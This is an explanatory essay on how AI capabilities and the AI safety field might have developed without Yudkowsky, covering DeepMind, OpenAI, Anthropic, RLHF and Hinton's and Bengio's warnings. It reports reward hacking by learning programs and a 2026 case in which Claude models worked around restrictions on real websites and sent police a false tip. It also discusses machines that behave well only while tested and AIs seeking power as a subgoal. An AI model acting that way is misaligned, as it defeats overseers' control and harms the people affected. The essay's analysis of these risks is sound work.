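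Goertzel's experience shows how hard it was to raise money for AGI. In October 2010, around the time DeepMind was starting, he described in *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010) the smallest team with which he could make reasonably fast progress, and wrote that his answer had hardly changed in five years. His company could pay for only a small amount of work on OpenCog, his AGI project. Goertzel had known Yudkowsky for much longer than Hassabis had, so knowing Yudkowsky was not enough to get a project funded. Hassabis had other advantages. He had been a chess prodigy and a game designer, and by most accounts he was very persuasive. He might have won over another investor, but Goertzel's years of waiting suggest this could have taken a long time.

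The delay would probably not have lasted beyond the early 2010s. Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have backed it. By late 2012 he had decided not to invest more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history. If AI was already too mainstream for Thiel, other investors should have been easier to find, although Hassabis was still spending half his time looking for money in California. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, though Facebook had offered more. Without Yudkowsky's introduction, Hassabis and Legg might have started two or three years late, or gone to work directly for Google or Facebook.

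Legg doubts that DeepMind changed the speed of AI much. He told Patel that it could take on bigger projects than academic groups, and that AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, had changed some people's minds about AI. But he said the research community was much larger than DeepMind, and that the company had "maybe" sped things up a bit. Patel had just suggested that companies founded for safety might mostly have made AI more capable, so Legg had a reason to play down DeepMind's effect. He also left out one of its largest effects, provoking Musk.

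### Fear of Google

In early 2014 Musk tried to buy DeepMind, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. Hassabis chose Google, mainly because it could promise enough computing power. Musk may have prompted Google's offer by boasting about his stake in DeepMind to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Page thought it "speciesist" to worry that AI might replace humanity, which appalled Musk.

Hassabis did not fully trust Google either, so he had bargained for a committee to oversee DeepMind's technology, and he invited Musk to join it. The committee met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In 2015 Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others, and Hassabis felt that Musk had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them against it. Mallaby tells this largely from DeepMind's side. He talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's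 New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*.

Musk described the same motive. Fortune (2023) reported that he had imagined OpenAI as an open-source nonprofit that would act as a counterweight to Google. Altman had much the same aim. In a May 2015 email to Musk, made public through their later lawsuit, he wrote that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google developed it first.

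Bostrom's *Superintelligence* probably influenced Musk less than its fame suggests. He had tried to buy DeepMind some months before the book came out, so it can't have started his worry about AI. It may have influenced Altman more. He was writing about the dangers of machine intelligence on his blog by February 2015, a few weeks after the Puerto Rico conference where, by some accounts, Musk got the idea for OpenAI.

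Other people could have supplied much of this. Musk had his own fortune, and *Elon Musk is a 'jerk' but was a 'talent magnet' for OpenAI* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Altman credited Musk with attracting the company's early staff. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher whom Hassabis was trying to keep at Google. Many people in Silicon Valley want to compete with Google, and that doesn't require a theory of superintelligence. But few of them would have started a nonprofit research laboratory with no product. That made sense mainly to people who thought that AGI was possible, that it was dangerous, and that Google might soon have it. Without Yudkowsky, fewer people would have believed the first two, and if Google had not bought DeepMind, the third would have been less alarming. Google would probably still have faced a rival, but perhaps not in 2015, and perhaps not one so determined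 to build AGI.

### The split at OpenAI

Anthropic depended more heavily on the existing concern about safety. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) attributes the split at OpenAI to a fundamental disagreement over how seriously to take the risk of AI devastating civilisation. Dario Amodei took it very seriously, distrusted Altman's conduct, and left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. Hao connects their outlook with effective altruism. Without Yudkowsky, that movement would probably have taken up AI risk later. Amodei had also known Legg since about 2005 and had talked with him on and off about AGI safety.

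Raising money was easier for Anthropic than it had been for DeepMind. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, but its founders had already helped to build GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, so other investors would surely have been interested. Without the worry about safety, though, the founders would have had no reason to leave OpenAI.

Anthropic was founded after GPT-3, so it can't have affected the arrival of large language models, but it did affect when the public noticed them. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Anthropic had built a chatbot much like ChatGPT but not released it, and OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own. Concern about safety may therefore have delayed Anthropic's chatbot and accidentally sped up the release of ChatGPT.

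### Chips, photographs and translation

Much of the progress behind these companies happened independently of Yudkowsky's institute. Deep learning uses neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units. Training repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections between the units to improve the program's answers. Geoffrey Hinton and a few others had been working on such networks since before Yudkowsky started school.

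In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever, entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to identify objects in photographs. It won by a wide margin. They had trained it on graphics chips designed for video games. Drawing a game's scenes and training a neural network both take a huge number of simple calculations that a chip can do at the same time, so people who wanted better-looking games had already paid for most of the hardware. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that academics had assembled and labelled. "We didn't do ImageNet," Legg reminded Patel. Legg thought ImageNet had done a great deal to attract investment.

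Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. Earlier networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, so no step could start until the one before had finished. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, which suits graphics chips well. Large language models are transformers trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of text.

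Even the idea that prediction might lead to general intelligence had other sources. Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's thesis, had described an ideal agent that combines a perfect predictor with a search for the actions that earn the most reward. No computer could run it, but it implied that an extremely good predictor would solve much of the problem. In his 2008 thesis, Legg suggested measuring a machine's intelligence partly by how well it filled in missing words.

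By the end of 2017, all the main ingredients of a large language model existed, and several rich companies could have combined them. Somebody would very likely have done so without Yudkowsky. We can't infer when, because somebody also had to decide that a much larger model was worth the money before anyone knew how good it would be.

Suppose that two companies have the same chips and have read the same papers, that training such a model costs $8 million, and that the price of computing halves every two years. The company whose leaders believe that size is the path to AGI will pay at once. The other, which regards the model as a gamble worth $2 million, will wait four years for the price to fall that far.

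OpenAI's leaders were unusually willing to bet on larger models. Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force, and around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how reliably models improve as they get larger. Google had invented the transformer and built language models, but it had not made them central to its strategy. The essayist Gwern considered GPT-3 the decisive public evidence that more computing power and data would keep producing more intelligence.

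It is therefore reasonable to assume that AI would have progressed at the same pace without Yudkowsky up to 2012, and roughly right to assume so up to 2017. The assumption is no longer reasonable after 2017, because the pace increasingly depended on OpenAI, which Altman says he might not have started without Yudkowsky.

### Months or years?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the subject seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". According to DT Next, he also suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Yudkowsky did not welcome the compliment, because he wanted nobody to build AGI. Altman knows better than almost anyone what influenced him in 2015, but he has no special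 knowledge of what Google or anyone else would have built without OpenAI. Some observers also suspect that he talked about safety partly to disarm critics who could have made his work disreputable.

A participant in one online debate said that Yudkowsky sped up a process already under way, and guessed that without him, Bostrom or any direct replacement for them, AI in 2025 would have been six months to a year behind where it was. Thinking machines were already a standard topic in philosophy classes and science fiction, Kurzweil and Moravec were already forecasting when computers would overtake people, and plenty of ambitious programmers were looking for something to do with faster chips. If Yudkowsky had not introduced one founder to one investor, other founders and investors would have met a little later. Legg's experience fits this view, since he told Patel that researchers about to publish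 often discover that somebody else has just had much the same idea.

Another participant in the debate thought this far too confident, and argued that without DeepMind and OpenAI, large models would have arrived years later. Microsoft and Facebook might have led the field instead, and they might not have concentrated on language models. Technologies can also go a long time without much demand, as solar power did in the 1970s and 1980s. Mallaby's history offers some support for this view. When Hassabis talked to Mark Zuckerberg about selling DeepMind to Facebook, he concluded that Zuckerberg could not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

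Part of this disagreement is about what to remove from history. The scenario in which scaling comes years late removes all three safety-minded companies, as well as Hinton's and Russell's worries about AI. That is a much larger change than Yudkowsky losing interest in the subject as a teenager around 1996. Legg would still have read Kurzweil, and Musk would still have been rich and afraid of Google.

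Better records could answer some of the remaining questions. A list of the investors Hassabis approached in 2010, with their answers, would show whether he could have raised the money without Thiel. Google's internal proposals from 2018 to 2020 would be more useful. If its researchers had won approval for a model the size of GPT-3 before they heard of OpenAI's, then OpenAI brought scaling forward by months. If managers kept rejecting such proposals until GPT-3 appeared, it was probably years. It would also help to know how many other laboratories, in China and elsewhere, had begun similar projects independently of OpenAI.

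On the evidence so far, a delay of one to three years seems most likely for a model like GPT-3. Google had the money, the chips and the transformer, so a much longer delay is hard to believe. But Google already had all three in 2018, and OpenAI still built such a model first. Some of the delay would have disappeared later. In the example above, the cautious company sees after four years that its gamble has paid off, and by then $8 million buys four times as much computing as it used to, so the company could catch up quickly.

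A later start for deep learning would also have delayed the alarm its results caused. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought Legg's forecast was crazy until they abruptly changed their minds in 2023, and Selman had been waiting for machines that could see and hear. If the machines that impressed them had arrived two years late, their warnings would probably have come about two years late too. If AI had then advanced at its usual speed, the delay would not have reduced the time left for safety work. But if it had advanced faster as companies caught up on cheap computing power, anyone who waited for impressive results before starting safety work would have had less time for it.

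## Safety research by machine-learning engineers

Engineers had a reason to work on safety long before AI caused much alarm, because their programs kept doing the wrong thing. An engineer whose robot falls over, or scores well without doing its task, wants to fix it regardless of what they think about superintelligence. The question is how much of today's safety research would have come from such fixes alone.

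### A bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm taught a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A program that learns by trial and error may take a very long time to reach a distant goal even once, so they gave theirs small rewards along the way, a technique from behavioural psychology called shaping. At first they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles, earning a reward on every lap.

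This was reward hacking, two years before Yudkowsky co-founded his institute. A year later Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced this and other "bugs" to a common cause and offered a general repair. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which says roughly how promising it is. When the program moves from *s* to a new situation *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

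F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the bicycle starts at a place with potential 0, and a place nearer the goal has potential 10. Riding to the nearer place earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Riding back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, but this comes one step later, so it counts as 0.9 × −10 = −9, and the round trip earns 0 in total. On a long ride, the potentials along the way also cancel, leaving an amount that depends only on where the ride began, which the program can't change. The extra rewards can therefore speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best.

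*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that hardly any other change is safe. A designer can multiply all the rewards by the same positive number, but any other adjustment may make a worse behaviour look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended this result to describe all the changes that preserve the best behaviour in a given task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that a humanoid robot trained with the method learned only slightly faster, but that the rewards were easier to tune.

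The theorem protects a task from badly chosen hints, but if the task itself is badly chosen, the program will still pursue the wrong thing. Almost two decades after the bicycle example, a program that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the course. The points were the game's own score, so there was no hint to correct. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this.

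Engineers noticed reward hacking without Yudkowsky's help. But in the 1990s they treated it as a fault in a training method, and once they had a fix they went back to teaching machines skills. Even Russell, who was already asking what would happen if AI succeeded, did not present the 1999 paper as a safeguard in case it did.

Adversarial examples have a similar history. In 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and several colleagues were studying how neural networks represent images when they found that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. This is possible partly because many tiny changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in the network's output. A large literature on attacks and defences followed. It would very probably have existed without Yudkowsky, because anyone who wanted to put a neural network in a car or a spam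 filter had reason to read it.

### Learning from human judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs, is a harder case. According to Ough, every major large language model now depends on it. It is the most widely used product of safety research, and the people who made it work were worried about advanced AI.

The idea is older. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas described TAMER, in which a person watches a program at work and signals approval or disapproval, and the program learns to predict those signals. By 2012 several groups had tried asking people to pick the better of two attempts at a task, which is often easier than scoring either one.

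In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues followed the same basic approach as one of these groups and collected comparisons much as another had proposed. They saw their contribution as scaling the method up. One earlier system had handled movements with only four degrees of freedom and relied on hand-coded features. Another had used simulated judgments rather than real ones. Christiano and colleagues used people's judgments to train large neural networks on Atari games and on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

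Their system had two parts that learned at the same time. One controlled the robot, and the other, the reward model, scored the robot's behaviour. A contractor watched two clips of the robot, each lasting one or two seconds, and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. The reward model learned to predict these choices, and the part that controlled the robot learned to earn high scores from it. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be hard to specify in a formula.

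To get from choices to scores, they used a statistical model from 1952. If the reward model gives two clips the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a person will prefer the first is

*e*^*r*₁ / (*e*^*r*₁ + *e*^*r*₂).

With scores of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so 102 and 101 would also give 73%, while a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. If the person chooses the second clip, which the model had given a 27% chance, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Chatbot developers now apply the same formula to pairs of written answers.

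People also make mistakes when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one time in ten the person picks at random. This lowers the 73% to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50% = 71%, and limits the probability to 95% however large the gap. Without this allowance, a single careless click on an easy pair could distort the scores badly.

The robot could still exploit weaknesses in the learned reward model, so Christiano and colleagues had to keep collecting new comparisons during training to prevent this.

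### Would engineers have invented RLHF anyway?

At least four of the paper's six authors had been thinking about the dangers of advanced AI, or had worked among people who were. Shane Legg and Dario Amodei had discussed the subject with each other for years. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano had both spent time at Bostrom's institute. According to Filan (2021), Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team. He had been thinking about AI since about 2010, and knew Yudkowsky's arguments well enough to disagree with them in detail. The paper gives recent concern about misaligned AI as one reason for the work, citing Bostrom and Russell.

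Christiano wanted to build RLHF because he expected it to fail eventually and wanted to work on the problems that would arise. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to do what they rated highly. This would break down when people could no longer judge the consequences of an action, or when a machine behaved well until it was too late to stop it. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took no interest in what would go wrong later. He had considered using simulated judgments to show that the method could work, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing.

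In October 2023 Christiano told Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that he had pretty much expected RLHF to happen at some point, so his work was "mostly a case of acceleration". He called RLHF a very simple idea and a natural thing to do. Earlier that year he argued in an online debate that others would have developed it once it mattered commercially. He thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have come up with it or something equally good.

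One critic in that debate doubted this. As far as the critic knew, no other laboratory mainly trying to make AI more capable had set up RLHF between the release of GPT-3 in 2020 and that of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Anthropic had, but with many of the same people. The critic added that Schulman was concerned about safety, so he was poor evidence of what an ordinary engineer would do.

The two sides also disagreed about whether companies needed RLHF. Companies could instead have people write good answers and train the model to imitate them. Christiano thought that a ChatGPT trained this way would have caused a similar stir. The critic pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which was hostile to some users and which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. But Microsoft may have trained it badly. Another participant noted that Google's LaMDA,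 also trained without RLHF, did not constantly repeat itself as Bing's chatbot did.

The critic's evidence covers only about two and a half years, before ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted such a chatbot. A company that tried to serve them would soon have discovered that its model ignored requests or insulted customers. The papers on learning from comparisons had already been published, and paying people to choose between answers is much cheaper than paying them to write answers. As Christiano told Patel, some degree of alignment makes AI far more usable, which is a good reason to expect companies to pay for it. Without the safety researchers, RLHF or a close substitute would probably have arrived a year or two after the first chatbot as popular as ChatGPT. If large language models had also come one to three years late, chatbots would have had RLHF perhaps two to five years later than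 they did.

Companies would have had less reason to ask Christiano's next question, what to do when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 with a plan to start with RLHF and then have AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. Christiano wanted to use AI assistants to help people evaluate other AIs. Both were planning for RLHF to fail when hardly anyone else thought it worth trying. Engineers who came to RLHF through customer complaints would probably have taken up this question only after their customers had started relying on answers they couldn't check.

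### "Concrete Problems"

In June 2016, a year before the paper on human preferences, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five problems that researchers could start to study with existing machine learning. It illustrated each one with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Three of its six authors, including Amodei and Chris Olah, worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. The others were Schulman at OpenAI, Christiano at Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford.

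| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Earlier research, as the authors saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | Little |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that it no longer sees one | Little |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone, because its owners can't check every item | Some |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | A lot |
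| Distributional shift | Use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor | A lot |

The problems that had a large literature were the ones engineers could hardly avoid. A robot that learns by trial and error can break itself. Speech recognition offered everyday examples of distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained on. Systems of the time often misheard noisy or accented speech and were usually confident in their wrong transcriptions. Amodei had worked on speech recognition and had found that training on many kinds of recordings helped.

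"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that researchers had neglected side effects and reward hacking partly because their machines were too simple. A program that can only recommend a film has few chances to cause side effects, and a program has to be fairly sophisticated to cheat in a dangerous way. If so, better machines would eventually have drawn attention to both problems, with or without Yudkowsky.

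It takes some thought to see why side effects are difficult to prevent. A robot penalised for any change to its surroundings would also try to stop everyone else from changing them. One could instead penalise only the differences between what the robot does and what would have happened if it had done nothing, but doing nothing can itself cause harm, as when a robot carrying a heavy box drops it. An engineer with one broken vase would more likely add a penalty for breaking vases than look for a general solution. Weld and Etzioni had looked for one in 1994, so the question did not depend on fear of superintelligence. But the more recent discussion that Amodei and colleagues cited came from Stuart Armstrong at Bostrom's institute.

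Amodei and colleagues distanced themselves from that circle. They wrote that one need not invoke superintelligence to discuss accidents, and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. They placed Bostrom's institute and MIRI in a "Futurist Community", and found MIRI's work more philosophical than their own. But their acknowledgements thank Legg, Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky as well as senior Google engineers. A Future of Life Institute grant, part of the programme that followed the Puerto Rico conference, also supported Christiano's share of the work.

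"Concrete Problems" is therefore poor evidence that machine-learning engineers would have founded the field by themselves. The paper took a worry that came partly from Bostrom and Yudkowsky and restated it as experiments that Google would let its staff run. Without the paper, research on safe exploration and distributional shift would have carried on much as before. But researchers might not have seen those topics as belonging to the same subject as reward hacking, and a young researcher who wanted to work on "AI safety" would not have had the paper's list of problems to start from.

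### How much of the work do academics do?

If engineers and academics already do most of the research that matters for safety, its founders contributed less to the field than its own histories suggest. The online essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* responds to a 2017 estimate by the charity 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. It estimates that academics in neighbouring areas contribute at least on the same order as researchers connected with effective altruism.

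Nobody has counted how much academics in neighbouring areas contribute to AI safety, but a Fermi estimate can approximate it by multiplying rough guesses of how many there are and what share of their work is relevant. If there are 10,000 of them and 1% of their work bears on the safety of advanced AI, they contribute as much as 100 full-time specialists. At 0.1%, they contribute as much as ten, and at 5%, as much as 500. Nobody knows the share to within a factor of ten, so the conclusion depends mostly on that guess.

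The essay's author was confident that academics contribute a notable amount, but was not confident in the figures. The estimate does not adjust for the quality of the research. It is also based on a definition of alignment as safe behaviour, while some researchers think guarantees about a system's motives are needed as well. There is also no census of safety researchers to compare the academics with. The estimate may be too low in one respect, because some academics care about the problem but don't say so in public, perhaps to protect their reputations. One reader agreed that there were few specialists, but would still much rather have had their work from the previous ten years than everyone else's.

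The estimate is also weak evidence about a history without Yudkowsky because it describes academics in a world where the field already existed, and some of them had read its books or taken its money. It adds together people who may never have heard of one another. Ten thousand researchers who each spend 1% of their time on something relevant may do useful work, but they do not share problems, institutions or funding, and nobody has the job of noticing what they have all missed.

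### What failures reveal, and when

By 2026 companies could illustrate safety problems with real incidents instead of imaginary cleaning robots. On 9 October Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Some of these actions happened during tests and others while staff were using the model. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the harm minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, which Fortune also reported, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

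By this stage, failures would prompt safety research however the field had begun. Someone who has never read Omohundro can still see that a machine that gets around restrictions is a problem. Any company whose product sent false tips to the police would have to do something about it, even if no one had written a paper on AI risk.

Commercial incentives alone might have prompted less safety research, however. A sceptic in an online discussion argued that companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers don't want a black box. Someone replied with a rough count of citations to recent papers on the subject, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind came first, followed by OpenAI, and everyone else was far behind. All three had founders who worried about superintelligence. They are also among the richest AI laboratories, so their wealth could also explain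 the result, but plenty of other rich companies sell AI to customers who would like to understand it.

Engineers learn well from failures that happen often, are easy to see and do little damage. The bicycle visibly failed on every lap, and its designers lost only some computer time. Chatbots that insult people are almost as easy to notice. Engineers would have found and mostly repaired faults like these without any theory.

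Rare failures take longer to appear. Suppose a model does something harmful, on average, once in every 10,000 tasks. A company that tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 37% chance of seeing no harm. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will do harm about a hundred times a day. The company will soon find out if somebody can recognise the harm, but recognising it may take a while. Anthropic was looking for such behaviour, yet the false tip went undiscovered for about two months, a delay that the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable".

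Failures that look like success are more dangerous than obvious ones, and RLHF may make them more common. It rewards whatever people approve of, so it removes only the faults they can see. A robot that hides a mess well enough will get better ratings than one that cleans up most of it. Christiano replies that researchers can study this deliberately, by training a model on the judgments of people who know too little and then having experts check the results. They can, but someone has to suspect the problem before anyone will pay for the experts.

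Testing also assumes that a machine behaves the same way during tests as it does afterwards. A machine that could tell when it was being tested could pass every test and cause no trouble until it was able to do serious damage. People might then have no chance to correct the problem after the first clear failure. Engineers who waited for failures would have built much of today's safety research, some of it only a few years late, but they would have had the least warning of the danger that most worried Yudkowsky.

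## The warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spent decades developing neural networks and shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize, with Yann LeCun. In the spring of 2023, alarmed that large language models worked much better than they had expected, both warned publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. If nobody had founded AI safety by then, they could have done so, with far more standing than Yudkowsky had in 2000. This is the latest of the plausible ways the field could have started without him.

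### Hinton's change of forecast

In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote talk at a meeting on AI at the Royal Society in London, where Bostrom also spoke. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported a conversation between them. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070", and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, and Hinton admitted that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". When the reporter asked whether people could control such a machine, Hinton said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. The one exception he mentioned was a baby controlling its mother, who is biologically wired to respond to it.

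Hinton doubted that people could control a superintelligence eight years before he warned the public about it. He may not have come to this doubt on his own, since he was talking to Bostrom at the time and had signed the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference.

In May 2023 Hinton left Google and told the *New York Times* that he had once thought such AI was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did, according to The Millennial Source's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023). His remark in 2015 confirms that he remembered his old forecast correctly. His departure is weaker evidence that he had changed his mind. He left at 75, and at 77 he told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75.

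Hinton's technical reason came from his own work. In an interview quoted in nbaradar's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said he had been trying to design analog language models that would use much less power. An analog chip computes with physical quantities such as voltages, and no two chips are exactly alike, so connection strengths learned on one may not work on another. Digital computers can run thousands of identical copies of a network. Hinton had known this for years, but comparing digital with analog computing made him realise how great an advantage it was.

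Each copy can read different text and work out how its connections should change. The computers then average these changes and apply the result to every copy. Together, a thousand copies can read in a day what would take one copy almost three years. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said in a talk that MIT Sloan reported.

People have to share what they know mainly by talking, which conveys about 39 bits per second, according to a figure Bengio quotes. If a model had a trillion connections and the strength of each were stored in 16 bits, sending them all at that speed would take about 13,000 years. A link between computers that carries 100 billion bits per second could send them in less than three minutes. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because a speaker can rely on what the listener already knows, but it shows why Hinton thought that machines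 with human learning ability would soon know far more than any human.

Bostrom had discussed similar advantages in *Superintelligence*, but Hinton needed only his own research to appreciate them. These advantages concern how much a machine could learn, which doesn't by itself make it harmful. Hinton expected harm because of machines' goals. In October 2023 he said that a machine smarter than people would create subgoals, and that a "very obvious" one was to get more power, because power helps with almost anything (CP24, *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says the world is heeding warnings*, 2023). This is instrumental convergence, which Omohundro had described in 2007.

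### Bengio reads Russell, then uses ChatGPT

Bengio had also known the argument for years. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from June 2023, he wrote that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. He signed the 2015 letter and later read a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible*. He wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he understood Russell's case "intellectually" but did not change his work. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and he focused on discrimination, autonomous weapons and medical uses of AI.

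He had several reasons for not worrying. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and people would enjoy many benefits from weaker systems first. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from existing systems, which would make it hard to design safeguards in advance.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its command of language. Then GPT-4 showed clear progress in reasoning, though he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. This weakened two of his reasons, because human-level AI now looked closer and might resemble the systems he already knew.

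Bengio also had evidence that most people lacked. For more than two years he had been working on a way to give neural networks deliberate reasoning, which he thought was the main thing they were missing. If his method or something like it worked, little might remain to be done to reach human-level AI. He changed his forecast for reaching it to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, and Hinton's point about digital copies persuaded him that superhuman AI would follow automatically.

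Bengio's account suggests that he worried about misuse before he studied loss of control in any depth. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. When he explained why, he wrote mostly about people who might use language models to attack democracy or public safety, and about how cheaply they could alter a harmless model to do so. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

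### What they saw and what they had read

In May 2023, Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* set out his argument as a series of definitions, hypotheses and claims. Most of the steps have a traceable source.

| Step in the argument | What Bengio based it on |
|---|---|
| People can build human-level AI, because brains are machines | A general consensus among scientists |
| A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people | Research on training networks across many computers |
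| This could happen soon | Recent language models |
| People could give such a system goals and let it act | Reinforcement learning, and AutoGPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent |
| It might adopt subgoals that harm people | The literature on AI safety |
| Nobody knows how to prevent this reliably | "Over two decades of work in AI safety", and the ease with which users got round ChatGPT's rules |

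The first four steps came from science and machine learning, and Bengio could have taken them without Yudkowsky. The last two depended on the existing field of AI safety. Around 2003, hardly anyone except Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the people around them was working on it. Bengio cited Russell, Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, but not Yudkowsky. One of his examples, an AI that uses most of the planet as a computer, closely resembles the machine in Bostrom's 2002 paper that turns the solar system into a calculator.

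Neither man passes the exposure test, because no dated text shows Hinton or Bengio worrying about losing control of AI before he had met the argument. But both had met it years before they gave their warnings and had carried on with their research, so the argument alone was not enough to move them. They acted when they saw that the machines it described might arrive soon.

Hinton probably needed little help from the theory to be alarmed by the same machines, because his argument takes only a few sentences. Most of it is that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, and that more intelligent things are coming. Bengio could also have worked out the step about subgoals himself. He knew of many programs in reinforcement learning that exploit their rewards, and he illustrated the danger with drug addicts and with companies that lobby to change the laws they are supposed to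 obey.

It might have taken them longer, though. Without a theory of how machines go wrong by themselves, both would probably have warned first about people using AI to do harm. Hinton feared governments in 2015, and Bengio's early fears in 2023 were largely of criminals and propagandists. Loss of control might have become a main concern only after AI agents had started to work around restrictions, as Claude did in 2026.

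Hinton and Bengio would also have had less evidence that alignment was hard. Bengio could point to more than twenty years of unsuccessful attempts at it. Without those attempts, he would still have known that users had gotten around ChatGPT's restrictions within months, but an optimist could have replied that companies had only just started trying.

Without Yudkowsky, Bengio could still have built on the work of Wiener and Good, and probably Russell's too.

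### Why LeCun disagreed

LeCun had signed the same letter in 2015 and saw the same language models, yet he played down Hinton's warnings. Evidently, an expert could know the argument and see the results without becoming alarmed.

LeCun disagreed with the other two. He thinks language models lack something essential, and in March 2026 his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion to build AI that can navigate the real world better than products like ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). He has also long argued that a machine would not want to dominate people unless somebody built that desire into it, so he does not seem to share Hinton's view that the subgoal is obvious.

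This is some evidence that Hinton and Bengio needed the theory as well as the results. A scientist who had never heard of instrumental convergence would, like LeCun, have seen that machines were becoming more capable but had no particular reason to expect them to seek power. But LeCun's low opinion of language models could explain his calm by itself. Personal circumstances may have mattered too. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, while Hinton was leaving Google and Bengio worked at a university. Bengio suspected that psychological biases affected people on both sides, himself included, and wrote that he often thought about his 20-month-old grandchild.

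With only three people, nobody can separate these causes. Still, if starting the field had been left to eminent scientists, it seems the outcome would have depended heavily on which of them found the argument convincing.

### The International AI Safety Report

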